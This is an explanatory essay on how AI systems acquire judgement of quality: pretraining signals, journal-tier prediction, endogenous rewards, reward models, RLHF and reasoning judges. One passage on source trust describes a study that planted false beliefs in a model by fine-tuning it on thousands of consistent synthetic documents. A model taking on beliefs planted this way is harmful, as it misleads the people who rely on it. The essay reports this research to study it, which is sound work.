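# How AI systems acquire evaluative judgement from records of human work

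## What is evaluative judgement, and which records of human work carry it?

Evaluative judgement is the ability to tell how good a piece of work is, or which of two pieces is better, even when no test can settle the question. Teachers use it to mark essays, and editors use it to choose articles. The term comes from research on higher education. Tai and colleagues (2018) defined it in *Developing evaluative judgement* as the "capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others". They wanted universities to teach it deliberately so that students could keep improving their own work after the course ended.

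AI systems now need evaluative judgement too, and they get most of it from records of human work. A record is anything people's work leaves behind that a model can train on, such as published papers, marks, votes, editors' decisions and corrections in a margin.

Evaluative judgement in AI systems now matters in practice because models do a great deal of work that no test can fully score, and other models increasingly assess that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into its codebase. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. To measure how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, Anthropic has another Claude decide which ones did. Much research lacks even the partial tests that software has. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren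 and Benton, 2026), a study of how well models judge AI safety research proposals, points out that AI safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, and no automatic check can score such forecasts today.

### Two pitches on an editor's desk

Suppose the editor of a management journal has room for one of two research pitches. One is for a study of why staff hide bad news from a new manager, and the other is for a study of whether people who work from home wait longer for promotion. Each is a page on the question and the theory behind it. The editor has to choose between them before anyone has collected data.

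In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) built their tests from very similar material. They took published articles and removed the methods, the results and the names of authors and journals, leaving only the research question and its theoretical framing. They argue that choosing among untested ideas is a judgement with no "oracle", meaning no outside check that gives the right answer.

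The education researcher D. Royce Sadler had described decisions of this type decades earlier, in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989). In his account, a qualitative judgement draws on several interlocking criteria, so an editor cannot simply add a mark for novelty to a mark for feasibility. Most of the criteria are fuzzy, with no exact point at which a pitch becomes original. A competent judge also works out which criteria matter in the case at hand, sometimes only after reading the work. There is often no independent way to confirm the verdict when it is made.

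Sadler uses "independent" in a strict sense. A program that counted the commas and prepositions in two essays would be an independent, though poor, method of comparing them. A second reader would not be an independent method, even if the two readers never spoke, because both make the same kind of judgement. An editor who asks a colleague about the two pitches therefore gets a second judgement, which is not an independent check.

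A mechanical test differs in kind from evaluative judgement. A unit test, for instance, is a short program that runs a piece of code, compares the result with the expected one, and returns pass or fail. Everyone who runs it should get the same answer. When developers use such a test to score a model during training, the score is called a verifiable reward. But tests and judgement often apply to the same piece of work. *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of computer code, which people judge for efficiency and conceptual elegance as well as for whether it meets its requirements. Anthropic similarly divides "good code" into code that works and code that another engineer can understand and build on.

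Judging well is also separate from making good work. Boud, Dawson and colleagues (2018) observe in *Creating an agenda for developing students' evaluative judgement* that a student could reach a high level of evaluative judgement and still be unable to produce anything good. Sadler explains that to improve their own work, people need an idea of the standard, the ability to compare their work with it, and ways to close the gap. Grading requires only the first two. Our editor may be unable to run either study and still choose well between them, and a model that scores highly as a judge may likewise write poor pitches.

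In science, this ability is often called research taste, but definitions vary. Gong and colleagues use the term for choosing which untested ideas deserve attention. The definition in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models plan machine-learning experiments, includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. A high score for "taste" in one study may therefore be weak evidence of taste as another study defines it.

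### How a language model comes to judge

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody labels the text as good or bad, but much of it consists of people's opinions of other people's work. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, reports the literary scholar Leif Weatherby's point that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from literary criticism to the rating scales on which people score a model's answers. The criticism is part of the ordinary text used in pretraining, while the ratings usually enter later, when developers train on them directly.

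Fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller set of examples of one task. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned models on 4,479 management pitches, each labelled by the standing of the journal that had published the underlying article: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. The model predicted the label from the pitch, and only its error on the label counted. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Giving all four labels equal probability results in a penalty of −ln 0.25, about 1.39, while giving the correct label a probability of 0.8 results in about 0.22. Training lowers the average penalty over thousands of pitch-label pairs.

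In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct output. Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a model that wrote out its reasoning before naming a label.

A judge model scores or compares pieces of work. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the work, C is its accompanying context and ŷ is the verdict. The judge may be a suitably prompted general-purpose model or a specially trained one, such as the journal-label predictor above. A reward model is a judge model whose scores are used to train another model. The journal-label predictor would become a reward model if a developer used its scores to train a second model to write higher-scoring pitches. Developers also use judges' verdicts to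 compare models and filter machine-written training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge*, so a judge's errors can end up in other models.

The form of a verdict affects how much a model can learn from it. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score better than the rest. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that answered true or false with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties between answers in all eight settings but led to better test results in only 10 of 16 comparisons.

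*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It turned experts' judgements of a small sample of rewrites into a rubric, and combined the rubric's score with an objective measure of search results. With this combined reward, scores differed within 44.6% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The search results improved by at most 6.7%, so most of the extra signal did not lead to better work.

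### What each kind of record keeps and loses

To get a model to choose between the two pitches as a good editor would, a developer could use several kinds of material from the journal's past.

| Record | At the editor's journal | What it reveals about quality | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished works | Published articles | What complete, releasable work in the field looks like | Dead ends and abandoned drafts; any statement of how good the work is |
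| Selections | Acceptances, citations, readers' votes | What people chose when they could not choose everything | The reasons, and often the options that lost |
| Ratings and comparisons | Referees' scores; a note that one pitch beats another | A direct answer to a question about quality | The reasons, and how carefully the rater read |
| Comments and edits | Referees' reports, marked-up manuscripts | Particular strengths and faults, sometimes with a better version | Whatever the reader found ordinary or could not put into words |
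| Records of process | Notes, version histories, activity logs | The order of decisions, including ones that someone later reversed | Unwritten thoughts; where the other path would have led |

Finished works are the most plentiful of these records and the furthest from the editor's situation. An author can revise a piece freely before releasing it, and as Sadler notes, the final version may keep no trace of the false starts. The editor has to judge work at that earlier stage, which the finished article doesn't show. Gong and colleagues turned articles back into pitches, but this only partly solves the problem, because every one of their pitches comes from a study that somebody completed and a journal accepted. Not all the pitches a real editor receives lead to such a study.

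Selections come from decisions in which somebody had to give something up, and fields have been storing them for decades. Individual referees are unreliable. Gong and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 48 studies that put agreement between peer reviewers at 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that thousands of these noisy decisions together still sort work consistently between more and less prestigious journals. That seems plausible, but a field can also follow a fashion consistently, and they themselves treat a journal's standing as a measurable proxy for quality.

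Some selections are closer than others to the decision an editor makes. Citations build up in the years after the editor chooses, and they depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. An acceptance at least records the kind of decision the editor has to make.

An explicit rating directly answers a question about quality, but the number alone doesn't show whether the rater held a considered view or made a mistake. Baig and colleagues had experienced AI safety researchers score model-written research proposals from 1 to 5. They put the researchers' initial agreement at 53%, where chance would give 50%. Some researchers really did disagree about how well a technique would work, but in other cases one of them had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the study kept only the preferences they felt strongly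 confident about.

Comments give only some of a reader's reasons, because readers remark on what stands out and pass over what they take for granted. Sadler adds that a teacher who marks the same piece twice may give it the same overall assessment with different comments, and that several assessors may reach the same verdict for different reasons. A referee's report is more like a sample of the referee's reasons than a full account, and the referee may have relied partly on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. Boud and colleagues write that, in teaching, standards are found more often in examples of work than in written specifications. Comments are probably most useful to a model when it also has the work they refer to.

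Only records of process preserve a wrong turn as it happened. Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers investigated a problem with Claude's help, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so this was not a fair comparison of person and model. But the test depended on having a record of the detours, which a finished write-up would probably have left out.

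Other process records contain much less information about judgement. Meta has installed software on its US employees' computers that captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, which cites Reuters. Meta aims to train agents in tasks such as navigating dropdown menus. Such a log can show that somebody deleted a paragraph, but not what was wrong with it. These logs are also sensitive, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*, reported in June that the company would pause the programme.

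### When is a judgement right?

Say a model prefers the pitch about bad news. Whether it chose correctly depends on the standard, and researchers use three.

One standard is agreement with experts. Baig and colleagues use it because nobody had carried out the proposals in their test, so human opinion was the only available answer. The final version has 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated 77% agreement among researchers. Anthropic applied the same standard when it called a new model more "tasteful". A spokesperson explained in Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) that the model's outputs came closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. But experts disagree, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This makes the labels more dependable but also removes the close calls, where an editor would most want help.

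Researchers can also score a model's judgement against selections that people have already recorded. Gong and colleagues count a model as right when it names the tier of the journal that published the article. This method can score thousands of cases without a new panel of experts, but it also gives full marks to a model that has learned to repeat the journals' mistakes.

The last standard is a later outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn have a model or a human expert design experiments, which a separate coding agent then runs. They judge the designs by the measured performance of the result and the amount of computing it took, without using anyone's opinion of the plan. They can do this because they chose tasks with quick feedback, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single processor. A study of promotions might take years, and an editor who funds one pitch never learns how the rejected one would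 have turned out. Citations don't fit neatly under one standard, since they are choices by later authors and also an outcome that follows the decision about a paper.

The standards can conflict. Most senior researchers might prefer the pitch about bad news while the journal accepts the one about promotions. A model that picked the bad-news pitch would then be right by the experts' preference but wrong by the journal's decision, and nobody could check the choice against an outcome because nobody ran the study.

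## What does a model learn about quality just by predicting human text?

The quality of a text helps a model predict how it will continue, even though pretraining text has no quality labels. A muddled essay will probably stay muddled, and a proof by a good mathematician will probably reach its conclusion. A model that detects such differences early in a text predicts the rest better.

A model can predict chess moves better if it can infer how strong each player is. Suppose half the games in a collection come from strong players and half from weak ones, and that in a certain position strong players choose the best move 80% of the time and weak players 30%. A model that ignores skill can do no better than give that move a probability of 55%, for an average penalty (the negative logarithm again) of about 0.69. If the model can work out each player's strength from the earlier moves, it can predict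 80% or 30% as appropriate, and the penalty falls to about 0.56.

Skill is a latent variable in this example: it doesn't appear in the record, but it affects what the record contains. With q for the author's level of skill, the ideal prediction is

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, q) × p(q | text)

where the sum runs over the possible levels of skill. Each kind of author would continue the text in a certain way, and the ideal prediction weights those continuations by how likely each kind of author is, given the text so far. A network doesn't have to carry out this sum explicitly, but training favours networks whose predictions come close to it.

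Opinions in pretraining text often appear next to the work they assess. Readers leave reviews under recipes, teachers write marks at the end of essays, and programmers correct each other's code on forums. In such cases the model has to predict the verdict from the work. If a management pitch came with its referee's report, the words after "The main weakness is" would depend on the pitch. A model could have some success by guessing a complaint that referees make about every pitch, but to predict those words more accurately it would have to find the weakness in this one.

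### Skill in chess games

Chess is a good place to look for a latent variable of this kind because players have Elo ratings, which estimate their strength from their results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the moves, written as a string of characters, and the models' only task was to predict the next character.

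Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal numbers as input, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. A probe on the same network with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so training had added a good deal of information about skill.

The model also used this information. Karvonen derived a "skill vector" from the difference between the network's internal activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games, then added it to the network while it played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. In games that started from 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 5.9%. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%,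 while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%.

One explanation Karvonen offers is that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model goes on to predict weak moves. If so, it was capable of playing better. Training a model to predict text gives it reason to recognise good work but not to prefer it, because when the text so far is poor, the accurate prediction is that the rest will be poor too.

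### The sentiment neuron

An older paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), found something similar for opinions. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained a network only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used a separate set of labelled reviews to fit a simple classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units and see which ones carried information about sentiment.

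One unit held nearly all of the network's information about sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. The unit also affected what the network wrote. Holding it at a positive value produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and holding it at a negative value produced mostly complaints.

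This "sentiment neuron" is early evidence that training a model only to predict text can produce a compact representation of approval. But the unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the hammock, which reviewers tend to say outright, not whether the hammock was any good. The researchers also needed labelled examples to find the unit and to establish which direction meant "good". The representation worked less well outside product reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, the whole network reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only common short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that a model trained on product reviews isn't sensitive to things like hospitality and location.

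### A reward in the logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which a developer can extract without further training. They call its output the endogenous reward.

The derivation starts from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Write Q(s, a) for the logit of token a after text s, where s is the prompt plus the answer so far. The model's probability for that token is

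π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

with the sum running over every token b in the vocabulary. (The full version has a scaling constant, which is 1 here.) Now define V(s) as the logarithm of that sum. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

So far this is only notation. The next step comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which runs reinforcement learning backwards: it takes recorded behaviour, assumes that the behaviour was good, and looks for a reward that would explain it. In this reading, Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from choosing token a and continuing well. That total must equal the reward for the token itself plus the value of the longer text s′ that results. The reward for one token is therefore

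r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Over a whole answer, almost everything except the probabilities cancels. Each V in the middle of the answer appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. By convention the value after the last token is zero, so the total is

log π(whole answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks those answers exactly as plain likelihood does. The answer the model was more likely to write ranks higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses common in the training data get a higher reward.

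This measures quality only under an assumption about the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the proof treats the training text as near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That may be reasonable for a small set of carefully chosen answers, but it is hard to believe of web text, which anyone can post. The reward that best explains web text is one for writing as people usually write.

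The experiments tested a somewhat different score from the one in the derivation. Li and colleagues gave early tokens more weight because they influence later ones. In their main test, each token counted 0.93 times as much as the one before, until the weight reached a floor of 3% at the fiftieth token. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. In the invented example below, a prompt with a V of 5 has two answers of two tokens each.

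| | Log-probabilities of the two tokens | V after the first token | Plain total | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | −0.5 and −1.2 | 7 | 3.30 | 2.89 |
| Answer B | −0.6 and −1.3 | 2 | 3.10 | 3.05 |

A is the more likely answer and has the higher plain total, but B scores higher when the second token counts for less. This reversal comes entirely from V. Adding the same number to every logit at one position in the text changes V but none of the probabilities, so the training objective doesn't determine V, and the proof doesn't cover what the weighted score measures.

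The weighted score did perform well on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers. It was right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four specially trained reward models. But its accuracy varied widely, from 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. On the hardest pairs it got 49.4%, no better than guessing. The score also came from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which its developer had already trained further to respond well to requests, so the result is weak evidence about what pretraining alone teaches.

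Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a mathematics model on its own judgements, and its average over five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Their argument implies that a second round would add nothing, because the new model is already the best one by the old reward. They also warn that the method could amplify the base model's biases, since the model would be rewarding itself for whatever fits the patterns it has learned.

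Plain likelihood also tends to favour short answers, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero and each extra token can only lower the total. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fine-tuning a model on demonstrations and scoring each token by its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under a copy saved halfway through. The score measures how much more likely the token became as training went on. In one example, a worker on $10 an hour earns 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime. The researchers altered a correct solution so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead, and the score dropped at the wrong digit while most of the other tokens kept about the same score. This is only one example, but it shows that an error can show up in a model's probabilities even when nobody has marked it.

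### Does a model learn whom to trust?

If a model learns about quality partly from people's verdicts, it matters whose verdicts it learns from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that pretraining text usually comes without information about its source. Insofar as models learn to tell sources apart, they must rely mainly on superficial features of style.

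Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to rely on one source more than another. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and wrote "definitions" stating which string stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the same people. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did.

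The second stage had new people and new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions. All of the new definitions were true, yet the model later answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The researchers call it implicit meta-learning, because the first stage had changed how the model learned in the second. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. When asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did even better if the definition had a tag it had never seen before than if it had the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

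Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly explain the main effect. Each training example would change the network's weights in a particular way. After the first stage, the changes from reliably tagged definitions were more similar to those from the matching questions, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. They stress that all of these results come from toy data.

A later experiment with more realistic documents found little sign of the effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, by fine-tuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents at a time. Different versions of the documents attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular, but the source made little difference to how firmly the model adopted them. It mattered more that the documents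 stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests. This might be a response to style, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

The two results are compatible. The random tags predicted perfectly which definitions were true, and in the second stage they were the only clue. The documents about cakes all agreed with each other, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one. But neither experiment shows that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to give more weight to a careful referee than to a careless one, and the newer one suggests that how often a claim is repeated may influence a model more than the reputation of its source.

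Developers can supply the missing information themselves. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it during most of pretraining, and found that a suitable address in the prompt could later steer the model's behaviour. Scrambled addresses also worked in training, which suggests that the addresses helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that this kind of training makes models worse at inferring hidden properties from short prompts. The same could well happen with quality, because a model that is always given the journal's name has less need to learn to judge a pitch from its text.

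### What a model's literary scores respond to

A researcher can ask a model directly to judge quality. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did this with DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Models of this type get more training after pretraining, so prediction alone doesn't explain what they do. Moëll collected 30 texts, five in each of six tiers: literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forum posts. The model named the tier of each text and scored its quality out of 10.

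Over five runs, it named the right tier 79.3% of the time on average, compared with 17% for guessing. But the tiers are also genres, and a reader needs no literary judgement to distinguish a forum post from a report on interest rates. Two of the six errors in the first run were placing George Orwell and Joan Didion among the literary authors, which Moëll thinks was arguably correct.

In its written reasoning, the model often praised good texts for their precise vocabulary, craft, depth and voice. To test whether these qualities affected the scores, Moëll took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and Orwell and made each one worse in several ways.

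| Change to the passage | Average loss in score |
| --- | --- |
| Common synonyms in place of unusual words | 0.41 |
| No metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 |
| Neutral prose in place of the author's voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler, more fragmented sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

Plainer words lowered scores about a seventh as much as simpler structure did. These are averages, and the effect varied widely between authors: neutral prose lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. A second reasoning model, Qwen QwQ, ranked the 30 texts in a similar order, and plainer words lowered its scores by almost exactly the same small amount (0.40), although the vocabulary comparison rests on a single run.

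So the model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what changes its scores. It is harder to tell whether the scores themselves are wrong, because Moëll had no human ratings for comparison, and changing "spiteful" to "mean" may not bother human readers much either. The changes were also made by hand, and another researcher might have simplified the same passages differently.

Fame may also have influenced the scores. The model named the author or the work in its reasoning for 6 of the 30 texts, all in the top two tiers. Moëll therefore wrote five new passages in the styles of the literary authors, with unfamiliar characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Some of that gap could be a bonus for famous writers, but an imitation of Woolf is also likely to be worse than Woolf, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The large drop in scores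 for the spoiled passages is some evidence that the model wasn't only rewarding famous texts. Moëll suggests that a better test would be to use excellent passages by accomplished writers who aren't canonical.

### Likely sentences and good ones

The obvious objection to learning quality from prediction is that likely text isn't the same as good text. One of Moëll's imitations can serve as a test. Its model was Morrison, and it begins "The barn remembered." A blander writer might have put "The barn was old." (Morrison's own openings would be a worse choice, because a model may find a famous sentence likely simply from having seen it many times.) Suppose that a model has just read "The barn" and gives the two continuations these probabilities, which are invented but not outlandish:

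| Sentence | In ordinary prose | In an admired novel | Second figure divided by first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The barn was old." | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.4 |
| "The barn remembered." | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 4 |

The bland sentence is more likely in both settings. Good novelists write plenty of plain sentences, so a model should predict one even when the context shows that the text is a good novel. The endogenous reward, summed as in the derivation, would also rank the bland sentence higher. The objection therefore succeeds as a criticism of using likelihood as a score.

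The last column reverses the order. "The barn remembered" is four times as likely in the admired novel as in ordinary prose, so it should raise the model's estimate that the author is skilled, while "The barn was old" should lower it. Skill is the latent variable from the chess example, and judging by it can favour a sentence that is improbable in every setting. The subtraction in *Beyond Imitation* relies on a similar comparison, between a later and an earlier copy of one model. Inferring skill this way can fail, because a bad writer who personified every building would get the same credit as a good one.

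A developer can also ask the model directly to rate the passage. DeepSeek R1 gave the one about the barn an average of 9 out of 10. A model can assign a sentence a low probability and still rate it highly, because the probability of the sentence and the probability of a favourable verdict on it are different quantities. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the probability of a favourable verdict as a special case of their reward, in which the "answer" is the single word "Yes" after a question about the work. On RM-Bench, that method did worse than their own score overall, at 64.6%, but better on the hardest pairs, at 57.8%.

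But a verdict of this kind is still a prediction of what people would say about the work. If referees in the editor's field habitually undervalue studies of why staff hide bad news, the most likely report on such a pitch is unfavourable, and a model that predicts reports well will undervalue the pitch too.

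## How do comparisons and ratings become a score?

A developer with access to a journal's past decisions can train a model directly on them as preference pairs. Each pair consists of two items and a label for the one people preferred or selected. The pair records that an editor chose the pitch about bad news over the pitch about promotions, but not by how much. A reward model, however, usually has to give each pitch its own numerical score.

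The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item gets a score, r, and the probability that people choose item A over item B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches, but never reaches, 100% as A's lead grows.

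Suppose a reward model gives the bad-news pitch a score of 1.2 and the promotions pitch 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that people will choose the bad-news pitch 69% of the time. The training penalty, or loss, is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice.

| Recorded choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Relative push on the scores |
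| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad news | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Promotions | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The last column shows how strongly training raises the chosen pitch's score and lowers the other's. It equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so the surprising choice moves the scores more than twice as far. Pairs the model already predicts correctly and with confidence have almost no further effect, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. A gap of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points, and a player with that advantage should win about 69% of the points.

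The reward model has to use the text to score a pitch that nobody has compared with another. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that produces the logits with one that outputs a single number after the last token. They then train the network on the pairs until its scores fit the recorded choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 1.2 means only that people would tend to choose that pitch over one with 0.4, not that the pitch is good. If every pair compares two answers to the same request, scores for different requests aren't comparable either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

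Developers can also turn ratings into pairs. If a referee gives three pitches 5, 4 and 2 out of 5, the developer gets three pairs, each labelled with the pitch that was rated higher. This discards the sizes of the differences, since 5 against 4 produces the same label as 5 against 2. But it removes the effect of some referees being harsher than others, as long as both ratings in a pair come from the same referee.

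### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or define it in a formula. Their systems controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned to score behaviour from these choices, while reinforcement learning used the scores to train the system. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

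They changed the basic formula to handle ties and mistakes. When a contractor called two clips equally good, each clip was credited with half a choice. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people slip even when the difference is obvious. If a contractor picks a clip that scores 6 points lower than the other, the loss is about 2.95 instead of the basic formula's 6.0, so a single slip distorts the scores less.

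Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then applied the method to language in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries 61% of the time over those the posts' authors had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

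Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended this to a wide range of requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and called the result InstructGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, or learned the training examples too closely, because each answer appeared in several separate training steps. Processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step solved the problem. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But InstructGPT had also trained on people's demonstrations of good answers, so the improvement wasn't due to the reward model alone.

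In both OpenAI projects, reinforcement learning then trained the language model on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy from before reinforcement learning began. Suppose an answer scores 1.2 and π is 20 times as likely as π₀ to write it. With β at 0.05, the value in the main summarisation runs, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or about 0.15, which leaves a reward of 1.05. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of answer every time. It also keeps the model close to the kinds of text that raters compared, because the reward model's scores are unreliable elsewhere.

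Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four pitches score 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.4, the results are about 1.5, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Training makes the first two pitches more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary zero point that the Bradley-Terry model leaves in the scores. The scores can come from a model trained on preferences, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that a program that checks the answer, or a judge with a rubric, can also supply them.

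Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the scores and requires no further training. A model writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

### Judges that reason before they choose

Giving each item one score forces people's preferences into a single ranking. If people choose the first of three pitches over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third equally often, the formula predicts that they will choose the first over the third 83% of the time. This is useful when nobody has compared the first and third directly. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people may be inconsistent, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

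The formula also assumes that an item's quality doesn't depend on what it is compared with, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. But a referee may not notice that a pitch ignores an obvious alternative explanation until a rival pitch addresses it. A judge model that reads both pitches together could also detect the omission this way, especially if it writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

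Developers first built such judges by prompting general-purpose models, then by fine-tuning them, and more recently by reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads a request and one or more answers, writes down the principles it will apply, criticises the answers, and scores each from 1 to 10. Its training data recorded which answer was best but not why. During reinforcement learning, the judge received +1 if it gave that answer the highest score and −1 if it didn't. The choice of best answer is still usually somebody's opinion, but a program can check whether the judge matched it, so developers can train judges much as they train models on mathematics problems with known answers.

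When the judge wrote principles first, its average accuracy over four tests rose from 67.5% to 69.9%. Because the judge's reasoning varies between runs, Liu and colleagues could also run it 32 times on the same answers and add up the scores. This raised the average to 71.0%, or 72.8% when a second model discarded the weaker half of the runs. Their comparison model, which gave a Bradley-Terry score without any reasoning, averaged 68.6%. But on questions with checkable answers, it reached 66.7%, compared with 59.8% for the judge and 63.2% for the judge with 32 filtered runs.

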